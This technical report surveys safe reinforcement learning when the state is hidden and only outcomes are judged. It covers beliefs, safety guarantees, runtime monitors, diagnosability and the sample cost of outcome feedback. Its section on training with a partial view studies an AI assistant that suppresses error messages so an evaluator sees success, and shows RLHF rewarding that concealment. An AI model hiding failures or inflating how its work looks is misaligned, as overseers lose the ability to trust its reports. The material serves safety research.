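# Safe reinforcement learning when the state is hidden and only outcomes are judged

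## What the agent, the learner and the judge each observe

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that reflects how good the result was. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. Engineers use the technique in robotics, data-centre cooling and healthcare, and AI companies use it to fine-tune language models. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid harm while it pursues reward, and somebody should be able to check that it does.

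Many results in the field assume that the agent can read the complete state of its environment at every step, and that a reward and a safety signal arrive after every action. Real systems often lack one or both. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) observed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* that most safe reinforcement learning methods cover only fully observable settings and neglect noisy or imprecise sensors. The person who trains or certifies a system may also get only one verdict on each finished attempt. How much safety anyone can still learn or certify then depends on what the agent, the learner and the judge each observe.

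### States, policies and episodes

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. Here, "state" means everything about the environment that, together with the next action, determines the probabilities of what happens next, so once the state is known, knowing the past doesn't improve predictions.

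A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may pick one action outright or assign a probability to each. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the horizon is its number of steps. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode. Many papers discount this total, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

A designer could build safety into the reward as a penalty for accidents, but would then have to find a penalty that balances speed against harm in every situation. Hogewind and colleagues follow the more common practice of measuring safety violations with a separate number, the cost. An MDP with a limit on total cost is called a constrained MDP.

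In a small example, a robot makes one delivery along one corridor in each episode and chooses once whether to go fast or slow. The floor is wet with probability 0.1 and dry with probability 0.9. The robot falls half the time when it goes fast on a wet floor, and never otherwise. The state is the condition of the floor, the reward favours speed, and a fall is the safety violation.

If the robot can see the floor, the best safe policy is to go fast when the floor is dry and slowly when it is wet. The robot then goes fast in 90% of episodes and never falls. This is the full-state benchmark.

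### Observations, beliefs and belief supports

Now suppose the robot has only a sensor that reads "wet" with probability 0.8 on a wet floor and 0.1 on a dry one. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation. It is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state. A constrained POMDP adds a cost and a limit on its expected total.

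An agent in a POMDP generally has to remember earlier observations and actions, because one observation may fit several states and the history helps to tell them apart. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) proved in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that even for avoiding bad states, the memory a policy needs can grow exponentially with the size of the model. When the agent fully observes the state, it needs only the current state.

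The belief condenses this history. It gives the probability of each state, given all observations and actions so far. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

Here P gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′, O gives the probability of observation z in state s′, and the denominator is the overall probability of seeing z, so that the new belief sums to one. In the robot's case the floor does not change between the start of the episode and the reading, and the sum reduces to the prior probability. A "dry" reading can arise in two ways:

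- The floor is wet and the sensor misses it: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
- The floor is dry and the sensor is right: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A "dry" reading therefore has probability 0.83, and the belief in "wet" after it is 0.02/0.83, or about 2.4%. After a "wet" reading, the belief is 0.08/0.17, or about 47%. Slightly more than half of "wet" readings are wrong because dry floors are so much more common.

The belief support is the set of states that are still possible, without their probabilities. For the robot it is {wet, dry} after either reading. A second "dry" reading with an independent error would lower the belief in "wet" to about 0.5%, and further such readings would lower it more, but no finite number would remove "wet" from the support.

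The support contains less information than the belief, but computing it requires less knowledge of the POMDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) updates the support using only the POMDP's graph, which lists the transitions and observations that can occur. Computing an exact belief also requires their probabilities. Even when all the probabilities are known, computing the best policy is undecidable in general.

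### Three parties with three views

This report has so far covered only what the agent observes, but what the learner and the judge observe also matters. The learner is the algorithm that adjusts the policy during training, together with the data its operators can feed it. The judge is the person or program that issues verdicts such as "stayed safe" or "task done". A trace is the record of observations, actions and labels that one party sees, and the three parties may have different traces of the same episode.

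The learner often sees more than the agent will. Robotics teams train in simulators, where the exact state is a variable in memory, and then deploy a policy that receives only camera images. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a related practice of training an expert policy on readings from expensive sensors that the deployed machine will not carry. Researchers call these extra inputs privileged information. They can reveal less than the full state, and *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) considers training with additional camera views or other partial signals.

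*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety. It trains two predictive models of the environment, one from the agent's observations and one from the simulator's state. During training, the components that estimate future reward and cost can use the privileged information, while the policy uses only observations. At deployment, only the policy and the observation-based model remain active. The paper reports higher reward and better safety than existing methods on two suites of simulated tasks.

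Huang and colleagues also present a theorem that, for any belief, the value computed with access to the state is at least as high as the value computed from beliefs. They take this to show that privileged training yields superior policies. But the higher value is an average, over the possible states, of what an agent could earn if it saw the state when it acted. In the robot's case, that average is the full-state benchmark, 90% fast and no falls, which a robot guided by the sensor cannot reach. The inequality alone does not establish that privileged training produces a better observation-based policy, so that claim depends on the experiments.

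Rewards can also be privileged, meaning available only during training. Some agents with several objectives choose each action based partly on the reward they have accumulated so far. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that such an agent loses part of its input if the reward signal stops once training ends. The best policy may then be different.

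The judge may see less than the agent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where the agent sees the full state and a human evaluator sees only observations. In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers with shell commands. An error occurs in each of two runs, but in one of them the assistant redirects the error message so that it never appears on the screen. An evaluator who takes a clean screen as a sign of success prefers that run, and training on such preferences teaches the assistant to hide errors. The paper notes that chatbot users are in a similar position when they give a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages that the model read.

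The robot's judge could be a supervisor who checks at the end of a delivery whether the robot has fallen. The supervisor may never see the floor, so a lucky fast run over a wet floor gets the same verdict as a careful one. The judge can therefore tell runs apart only by what is in its own trace, regardless of what the agent saw.

### Two separate losses

Hiding the state and withholding step-by-step feedback can each occur without the other. They are easy to confuse because both leave somebody with less information.

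Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study hidden state with full feedback. Every action yields a reward and a cost, both computed from the true state, but the state itself is hidden. The policy chooses actions based on the history of observations and actions. Hogewind and colleagues study the same setting with images, where the agent sees pixels and each step provides separate reward and cost signals.

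Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study the reverse case. Their agent sees every state it visits and every action it takes, but receives only the sum of the rewards at the end of the episode. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. A person asked to score each moment of a drive might refuse or take too long to be useful, but could reasonably be asked for one score for the whole drive. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of clinical trials, where the patient's outcome is known only after the full course of treatment. They distinguish process feedback (a reward for each step) from outcome feedback (a single value per episode). In their model, the learner sees the states under both.

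A hidden state lowers the best result that any policy can achieve. The sensor-guided robot cannot match the benchmark even after unlimited training, because a wet floor will sometimes produce a "dry" reading. When the state is visible, outcome-only feedback does not change the best policy but makes it harder to find. In the setting of Efroni and colleagues, the total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. That result relies on a score equal to the sum of the step rewards, which carries more information than a pass-or-fail verdict.

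### Four guarantees

"Safe" has several meanings of different strengths in this literature. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven mathematical versions. Four guarantees are enough for most comparisons. The robot policies in the table use the sensor, and the cost function assigns 1 to a fall.

| Guarantee | What has to hold | Robot policy that meets it | Period it usually covers |
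|---|---|---|---|
| No violation ever | No run that the model allows reaches an unsafe state | Always slow | Training and the finished policy |
| Violation with probability zero | The runs that reach an unsafe state have total probability 0 | Always slow | Training and the finished policy if the rule applies at each step; often only the finished policy if it caps a total |
| Violation rate below a bound | An episode has at most probability p of reaching an unsafe state | For p = 2%: fast only after a "dry" reading | One fixed policy, normally the finished one |
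| Expected cost below a limit | The average total cost per episode is at most d | For d = 0.02: fast only after a "dry" reading | The finished policy; a few methods include training |

The robot that goes fast only after a "dry" reading does so in 83% of episodes. It falls in 1% of episodes, because the floor is wet with probability 0.1, a wet floor reads "dry" with probability 0.2, and going fast on a wet floor causes a fall with probability 0.5. A robot that always goes fast falls in 5% of episodes. To rule out falls, the sensor-guided robot must never go fast, which means giving up all of the benchmark's speed.

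Chatterjee and colleagues note that the top two rows of the table are equivalent for staying safe in a model with finitely many states. A run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, and the product of those probabilities is positive, so any possible violation has a probability above zero. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) points out that this equivalence fails for reaching a goal. Someone who tosses a fair coin until it shows heads will succeed with probability one, even though an endless run of tails is conceivable. The two safety guarantees can also differ in models with continuous noise, because a single exact value can be possible and still have probability zero.

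These strict guarantees have a practical advantage when the state is hidden because they depend only on the support of the belief, which is the set of states with nonzero probability. Carr and colleagues use the result that if a safe policy exists from one belief, then one exists from every belief with the same support. A shield, which filters the agent's actions, can therefore work without probabilities. Violation rates and expected costs do depend on the probabilities, so a 2.4% belief in "wet" is very different from a 47% belief.

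Violation rate and expected cost agree for the robot because an episode can include at most one fall. They can differ in longer episodes, where a policy may be unsafe for several steps. For example, if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy that is unsafe for ten steps in 1% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.1 per episode. A policy that is unsafe for one step in 10% of episodes has the same expected cost, but its violation rate is ten times higher.

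The violation rate, which is the probability of at least one unsafe step, cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.1 also keeps the violation rate at or below 10%. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a bound on the violation rate with a stricter limit on expected cost, which is easier to optimise. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its cost function on the same principle and shows that discounting weakens the guarantee slightly unless the designer tightens the limit. The paper states that the two formulations are not equivalent, since an algorithm that enforces the cost limit can reject a policy that satisfies the bound on the violation rate.

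Whether a safety guarantee covers training depends mostly on the method. Carr and colleagues require that the agent never enter a forbidden state under any policy it uses during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise requires its constraints to hold with probability one throughout training. Expected-cost methods mostly have weaker guarantees. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, most expected-cost methods that learn by interacting with the environment have no proven safety guarantee, several have one for the policy they converge to, and only DOPE has one for training as well. Methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data avoid safety violations during training because the agent does not act until training is over.

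Even when an expected-cost guarantee covers training, it applies to policies rather than individual episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every executed policy to keep its expected cost within the limit, and states that a single episode may still exceed it. Its theorem also states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, all the executed policies meet the limit. The δ describes how often the learning procedure may fail to deliver the guarantee, not how often the robot falls.

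## When a verdict can be read off what was observed

A judge who sees the full state at every step can report a violation of "never enter an unsafe state" as soon as it happens, but generally cannot confirm that a run is safe until it ends, because a later step may be unsafe. The judge can confirm "reach the goal" on arrival, but cannot report a failure while the run continues, because it may still reach the goal. A fixed horizon makes both requirements decidable, since nothing after the last step can change the verdict.

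### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks a program against a written requirement while the program runs. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use requirements written in linear temporal logic, which describes infinite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their monitor reads a finite trace and gives one of three verdicts:

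- true, if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the requirement
- false, if no infinite continuation satisfies it
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not

Their worked example is a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. If a thread starts first, the verdict is false whatever happens later. If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is true, and until either happens it is inconclusive. A logic with only two verdicts would have to classify the unfinished run as correct or faulty, and either could mislead an operator.

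To build the monitor, Bauer and colleagues translate the requirement and its negation into two automata, each of which accepts the infinite runs that satisfy its formula. In each automaton they mark the states from which some infinite continuation would be accepted. The monitor tracks which states each automaton could be in after the trace so far. The verdict is false if the requirement's automaton has no marked state left, and true if the negation's automaton has none. The monitor therefore gives a verdict as soon as the trace justifies one. Its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement, but for a collection of requirements common in software practice, almost all monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

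Some requirements never get a final verdict. One example is "every request eventually gets an answer", because after any finite trace the system could still answer every request or leave the next one unanswered forever. Adding a deadline, such as an answer within ten steps, makes the requirement refutable.

The method needs no model of the system, so it counts every conceivable continuation, including ones the system could never produce. Bauer and colleagues warn that seeing the same state twice does not show that the system can repeat the loop forever, because a recorded state usually holds only a few variables of interest, and the rest of the system may have changed in between.

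### When two runs leave the same trace

When part of the state is hidden, a judge can label every finished episode correctly only if no safe run leaves the same observed trace as an unsafe one. If two such runs share a trace, the judge gives them the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. If no such pair exists, a judge who knows the model can label every possible trace correctly.

In the robot example, suppose the supervisor no longer checks for falls and sees only whether the parcel arrives. Suppose also that the robot gets up and completes the delivery after half of its falls. A delivery with a fall and one without now leave the same trace. The verdict on that trace must therefore be inconclusive, this time because of uncertainty about the past rather than the future.

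Later observations may settle whether a fault occurred. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) studies when they are guaranteed to. A system is diagnosable if, for some number n, the trace observed within n steps after any fault is one that only a faulty run could have produced. The judge therefore becomes certain of every fault within n steps. If the trace is still compatible with a fault-free run, the judge also knows that no fault occurred more than n steps ago.

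Two runs are enough to show how diagnosability fails. Let the robot make deliveries all day and send the signal "arrived" after each one:

- In run A, it never falls, and the signals are "arrived", "arrived", "arrived" and so on.
- In run B, it falls on the first trip, gets up, and sends the same signals forever.

If a finite model is not diagnosable, it has a faulty run and a fault-free run that produce the same observations forever, so no delay is long enough to tell them apart. This is because a model with N states has at most N² pairs of states. If a faulty and a fault-free run match for more than N² steps after the fault, some pair of states recurs, and the two runs can repeat the stretch in between forever.

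Suppose that a fall damages the motor, and a low-battery warning always appears on the third trip after a fall and never otherwise. The system becomes diagnosable with a delay of three trips. If the warning instead appears with probability ½ on each trip after a fall, the judge will eventually learn of the fall with probability one, but about one time in a thousand, ten trips pass without a warning. No fixed delay is enough, so the system does not meet the definition. If healthy robots sometimes send the warning too, each warning makes a fall more likely, but no number of them makes it certain.

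The policy also affects what a judge can diagnose. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, point out that designing the controller separately from the diagnostic system can significantly affect diagnosability, and design the two together. In reinforcement learning the policy is the controller, and training keeps changing it. If the robot learned to recharge after every trip, the low-battery warning would disappear, and a judge who relied on it would miss every fall.

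### Computing the risk when certainty is impossible

A judge with a model of the system can still calculate how likely danger is, given the trace. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) consider an aeroplane about to land on a runway that a maintenance vehicle may cross. The plane's perception system reports the vehicle's position with errors. Each hidden state s has a risk r(s), for example the probability of a crash within a given number of steps, and the monitor checks whether the risk after a trace τ exceeds a threshold.

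The model gives probabilities for the sensor errors but not for every decision of the vehicle's driver. The authors therefore consider every rule σ, called a scheduler, by which those open choices could be made, and take the worst case:

R(τ) = max over σ of Σₛ Pr_σ(s | τ) · r(s)

Under one fixed scheduler, this is ordinary belief updating. In the example, the vehicle starts on the right and is equally likely to stay there or move to the middle. The sensor reads "middle" with probability 1/3 if the vehicle stayed and 3/4 if it moved, so after a "middle" reading the belief is 4/13 for "right" and 9/13 for "middle". After a further "left" reading, the dangerous state, with the vehicle in the middle and the plane at its closest, has a probability of only 0.0001. A monitor that tracked only the belief support would still count this state as possible and have to treat it as a serious risk.

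Without a fixed scheduler, the monitor must track a set of beliefs instead of one. Junges and colleagues show that it needs to keep only the corners of this set, because the worst case always lies at a corner. But in some models with 2n + 1 states, the set has 2ⁿ corners, and dropping any of them can make the monitor underestimate the risk later. Rounding small probabilities to zero is also unsafe. In one small example, rounding ¼ to zero would make the monitor treat a possible observation as impossible.

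Their alternative avoids the exponential growth. It copies the model once for each step of the trace and sends every path that disagrees with an observation back to the start, which has the same effect as discarding the path and trying again. It also rescales all risks to lie between 0 and 1, then sends a path from each state s at the last step to a "danger" state with probability r(s). The highest achievable probability of reaching "danger" is the rescaled risk. Standard methods compute it in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the trace, although memory use grows with the trace.

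Both approaches were tested on simulated traces with a limit of one second per observation. The table shows how many traces out of 50 each method processed to a length of 500 observations. "Exact" and "iterative" are two ways of solving the copied model.

| Simulated task | States | Tracking beliefs | Copied model, exact | Copied model, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing plane, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
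| Landing plane, two-state sensor | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Robot with a draining battery, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Robot near another whose intention is hidden | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Robot that sees another only at close range | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

Belief tracking failed on almost every trace of the smallest model and on none of the largest. The number of hidden states that remain possible after a trace and how much the open choices spread the beliefs matter more than the size of the model. None of the three methods was reliable on all five tasks.

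Junges and colleagues assume that failures are visible when they occur and estimate the risk of future ones, whereas diagnosability concerns past faults. These monitors can also cover the past if the state includes a memory bit that records whether a violation has happened, and the risk is set to 1 wherever the bit is on. For a robot that always goes fast, 2.5% of episodes contain both a fall and a delivery, and 95% contain a delivery without a fall. After "delivered" is observed, the probability that the robot has fallen is therefore 2.5/97.5, or about 2.6%.

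That figure is only as accurate as the model, which has to include the fact that half of all falls end in delivery. Junges and colleagues left learned models to future work. Van der Maas and Junges address learning monitors in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025), and *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses learning the models.

### What a judge who misses violations can establish

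Often there is no model, and only the verdicts are available. Suppose a policy violates the safety requirement in a fraction p of episodes, and the judge catches each violation with probability q and never raises a false alarm. The judge records violations in a fraction pq of episodes. A violation rate of 5% with q = ½ produces the same pattern of verdicts as 2.5% with q = 1, so no number of episodes can distinguish the two cases.

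Bounding p requires a lower bound on q from another source. If the recorded rate is at most u and q is at least q₀, then p is at most u/q₀. False alarms only raise the recorded rate, so the bound still holds, but they can make it too pessimistic.

The supervisor who sees only deliveries has q = ½. The always-fast robot falls in 5% of episodes, and the supervisor records 2.5%. The robot that goes fast only after a "dry" reading falls in 1%, and the supervisor records 0.5%. A robot that goes fast after every "dry" reading and half of its "wet" readings falls in 3% of episodes. This breaks a 2% limit on the violation rate, but the supervisor records 1.5%, so the robot passes.

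The catch probability also depends on which violations the policy commits, not only on the judge. Suppose the judge catches 90% of visible violations and 10% of concealed ones.

| | Visible violations | Concealed violations | True rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% of episodes | 2% of episodes | 4% | 2.0% |
| After training | 1% of episodes | 9% of episodes | 10% | 1.8% |

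The recorded violation rate falls while the true rate more than doubles. Using the estimate of q from before training (50%) would give a new violation rate of 3.6%. To keep the estimate accurate, auditors would need to examine episodes of the current policy with fuller information, including episodes that the judge passed, since those contain the missed violations.

### What training does with a partial view

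The table assumed that training shifts violations towards the concealed kind. Lang and colleagues prove that something similar happens under stated conditions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs and the learner infers a reward function from their choices. The evaluator, who unlike the agent sees only an observation sequence o, forms a belief about which run produced it and prefers o to o′ with probability

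σ(β · (E[G | o] − E[G | o′])), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here G is the true total reward of a run, E is the average under the evaluator's belief, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking run. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the state. When each state always produces the same observation, RLHF therefore learns how good a run looks rather than how good it is, even with unlimited comparisons. The best policy by this measure has the highest average apparent reward.

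Numbers show the effect in the earlier example of an assistant that hides installation errors. Installing the graphics drivers earns 1, and a successful installation of CUDA, a further software package, brings the total to 11. A failed attempt with a visible error brings it to −4, and a failure with a hidden error to −4 − r, where r is the penalty for hiding. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, which is worth 1. Let r be 5, let installation succeed half the time, and let the evaluator who sees this log suspect a hidden failure with probability 0.2:

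- With errors visible, the attempt is worth 3.5 on average and looks like 3.5.
- With errors hidden, it is worth 1 on average and looks like 5.

RLHF selects the second policy. It would stop doing so if the evaluator's suspicion exceeded 5/(5 + r), which is 0.5 here.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy causes more overestimation than the optimal policy and looks better to the evaluator. The definition requires no intent to deceive. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when a policy reduces underestimation but earns less true reward. In their second example, a successful package installation leaves no message by default, and the agent can turn on detailed logs that the user would rather not see. If installation succeeds 90% of the time and the unwanted logs carry a penalty of 1, the agent's behavior depends on how strongly the evaluator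 believes that a silent log means success. Below 70%, the agent turns on the logs, while above 70% it skips the installation and still gets credit for it.

Their main theorem states that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by appearance but not in truth must show at least one of these two problems, provided that the truly best policy is not also best by appearance. The proof rests on an identity:

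apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The learned policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy. The evaluator must therefore either overestimate it more than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. The theorem does not apply if the evaluator knows the exact policy and the environment's probabilities and reasons perfectly, because apparent and true value are then equal. The paper calls that case unrealistic, and it would require the evaluator to know the catch probability of every new policy in advance.

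A learner could instead take the evaluator's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues show that this may not be enough, even if the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons, because feedback depends only on the average reward over runs that the evaluator cannot tell apart. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, true totals of 11 for each run produce the same feedback as totals of 1 without suppression and 21 with it. A learner that settles on the second pair has a reason to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the ambiguity. In the logging example the ambiguity is zero, so feedback determines the total reward of every run up to a constant, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause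 only small errors in the inferred reward.

In tests with simulated evaluators on four versions of these examples, standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected learner found the best policy in three. The theory predicted only two of those successes, and the paper attributes the other to luck because ambiguity remained. The environments were tiny, and the learner was given the evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody has for a real person.

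Evidence from language models followed within the year. Lang and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) as detailed empirical evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have a partial view or little time. They point to a possible remedy in Mallen and Belrose (2024), who study how to combine a few expensive evaluations made with full information and many cheap ones made with partial information. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the evaluator question the agent about what it did. That would require a reliable way to extract what the agent knows, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

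## What it costs to learn from one label per episode

Even a judge who never makes a mistake gives the learner only one label per episode, and the learner has to work out which steps earned it. How many episodes this takes depends on how the label combines the steps. If the label is the sum of the step rewards, the learner needs more episodes than it would with feedback on each step, but usually a manageable number. If the label shows only whether every step went well, the number of episodes needed can double with each extra step.

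### Recovering step rewards from totals

Suppose the robot crosses two corridors in each episode and chooses a speed in each. The learner sees the choices and the total reward:

| First corridor | Second corridor | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 1.1 |
| Fast | Slow | 1.4 |
| Slow | Fast | 0.6 |
| Slow | Slow | 0.9 |

Going fast in the first corridor adds 0.5 whatever happens in the second, and going slowly in the second adds 0.3. The totals do not fully determine the step rewards. Adding 0.1 to both first-corridor rewards and subtracting 0.1 from both second-corridor rewards changes neither the totals nor the best policy.

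With noise and many states, the learner does the same thing by regression. From a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the function r that minimises

Σ over episodes of (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

where R is the recorded total and H is the horizon. The approach goes back to Efroni and colleagues. In their setting the total is a linear function of how often the episode visited each state and action, so ordinary least squares is enough. Later papers allow much more general reward functions.

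The regression makes the predicted totals accurate for the behaviour policy, which collected the data, but the learner needs them to be accurate for a different, better policy. A common measure of coverage is C_sa, the largest ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the behaviour policy's, over all state-action pairs and steps. If the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, C_sa is at most 2. The same ratio for complete episodes can reach 2²⁰, or about a million.

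Researchers had long suspected that learning from totals depends on the second, much larger ratio. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the first is enough. With the total reward between 0 and 1, n episodes and |𝓡| candidate reward functions, the fitted reward misjudges a policy's value by at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method fits the reward on half of the data, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any standard offline algorithm, meaning one that learns from a fixed dataset. They conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder than step-wise feedback, up to powers of H.

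The difficult part of the proof is showing that large errors cannot go undetected because overestimates at some steps cancel underestimates at others. Given the current state, what happened before it is independent of what happens after it. If the errors before a frequently visited state varied a lot, errors after it could not reliably cancel them, and the regression would have penalised the misfit. States where the errors vary a lot must therefore be rare in the data. A new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often, so they stay rare. This argument requires the behaviour policy to choose each action based on the current state alone.

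Jia and colleagues also consider a learner that can start new runs from any state and see how they end. This lets it estimate Q, the average total that follows an action if a fixed policy takes over afterwards. Using Q as the step reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose one first action leads to a choice between outcomes worth 1 and 0, another leads to 0.8 for certain, and the fixed policy chooses at random. The Q-values add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on the route to 1 and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 on the route to 0.8, so the learner prefers the worse route. Using the advantage, which is Q minus the average Q in that state, avoids this. The advantages add up to 0.35 on the route to 1 and 0.15 on the route to 0.8, which is exactly how much each route improves on the fixed policy's average of 0.65.

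### Exploring with totals only

An agent that collects its own data has no guarantee of coverage in advance, so Chen and colleagues use coverability, C_cov. This is the smallest C_sa that any data distribution could achieve for all candidate policies at once. It depends on the environment rather than on a dataset.

In each round, their algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function together. It favours pairs with a high estimated value from the starting state, and penalises pairs that fit the recorded totals badly or whose values are inconsistent from one step to the next. It then runs H episodes. In episode h, the agent follows the new policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. With totals between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of C_cov · H³/ε² episodes, times a factor that depends on the size of the function classes. This is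 about H times the bound for a comparable algorithm with step-wise rewards. When transitions are deterministic, a simpler version needs only one episode per round and no separate reward function, because the reward at each step equals the drop in value.

Selecting the two functions together matters. Chen and colleagues give an example with two candidate reward functions, in which only the second step offers a real choice:

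| Candidate | First step | Second step, action A | Second step, action B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has only tried B cannot distinguish the candidates. If it fits the reward first and the regression settles on the rival, the agent keeps choosing B and stays 0.01 short of the best policy forever. Trying A once would show a total of 0.40 and refute the rival, but the proof assumes that ties between equally good fits always go to the rival, so the agent never does. The joint method favours the candidate that allows the higher value, 0.40 against 0.39, so with enough data it tries A. Jia and colleagues can safely fit the reward first because their dataset already covers both actions.

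A second example from Chen and colleagues has only two steps but needs exponentially many episodes. The agent must find a hidden direction v among exponentially many candidate directions in d dimensions. It picks a direction a at the first step, and that direction becomes the second state. The average rewards are

- first step: ⅓ · (1 + a·v + bonus)
- second step: ⅓ · (1 − a·v)

where a·v measures how closely a points towards v, and the bonus is ⅓ if a = v and 0 otherwise. With step-wise feedback, the second reward shows how close each guess was, and known algorithms come within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² episodes. In the total, the two a·v terms cancel. Every wrong direction then earns ⅔ on average and the right one earns 7/9, so the agent has to try directions one by one. This does not contradict the positive result, since an environment with exponentially many directions also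 has an exponentially large C_cov.

### The exact price for recorded data

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the price of outcome feedback for offline learning. Their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), repeats two operations:

1. The critic looks for a reward function and a value function that make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions. It pays a penalty for misfitting the recorded totals and for inconsistent values.
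2. The actor multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f/η), where f is the critic's value for that action and η sets the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

At deployment, OPAC picks one of the resulting policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. Because the critic is pessimistic, the data need to cover only the best policy, not every policy the learner might consider. If the candidate functions include the true reward and can represent the values that follow from it, the shortfall is at most about H² · √(C_sa/n). About H⁴ · C_sa/ε² episodes are therefore enough to come within ε of the best policy.

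No algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² episodes by more than logarithmic factors. In the example that proves this, each step has one state and two actions. The right action earns (1 + Δ)/2, the wrong one earns (1 − Δ)/2, and the behaviour policy chooses at random. The label is H with probability (total reward)/H and 0 otherwise, so it is correct on average but very noisy. Changing one action moves the probability of the high label by only Δ/H, and detecting this takes about H²/Δ² episodes. A policy that is wrong at a fixed share of the steps loses about HΔ. Setting this loss equal to ε gives Δ = ε/H, so the number of episodes needed is about H⁴/ε².

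For step-wise rewards, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of H³/ε² episodes. Outcome feedback would therefore need about H times as many episodes to reach the same error, or 20 times as many at H = 20. With the same number of episodes, its error would be about √H times larger. This compares the hardest problems of each kind, and the gap on a particular problem can be larger. In the example above, a separate noisy label for each step would reduce the requirement to about H²/ε².

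The powers of H in these papers are not directly comparable, because the papers scale rewards differently. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the size of the function classes.

| Paper | Data | Largest total reward | Episodes, as stated or implied | Episodes with totals rescaled to at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, reward fitting only | Recorded | 1 | H³ · C_sa/ε² | H³ · C_sa/ε² |
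| Chen and colleagues | Collected by the agent | 1 | H³ · C_cov/ε² | H³ · C_cov/ε² |
| Ren and Xie | Recorded | H | H⁴ · C_sa/ε² | H² · C_sa/ε² |

Even the last column can't be used to rank the papers, because their limits on what one step can contribute still differ after rescaling. In Ren and Xie, each step can contribute at most 1/H of the largest total, while in the other two papers a single step can contribute all of it.

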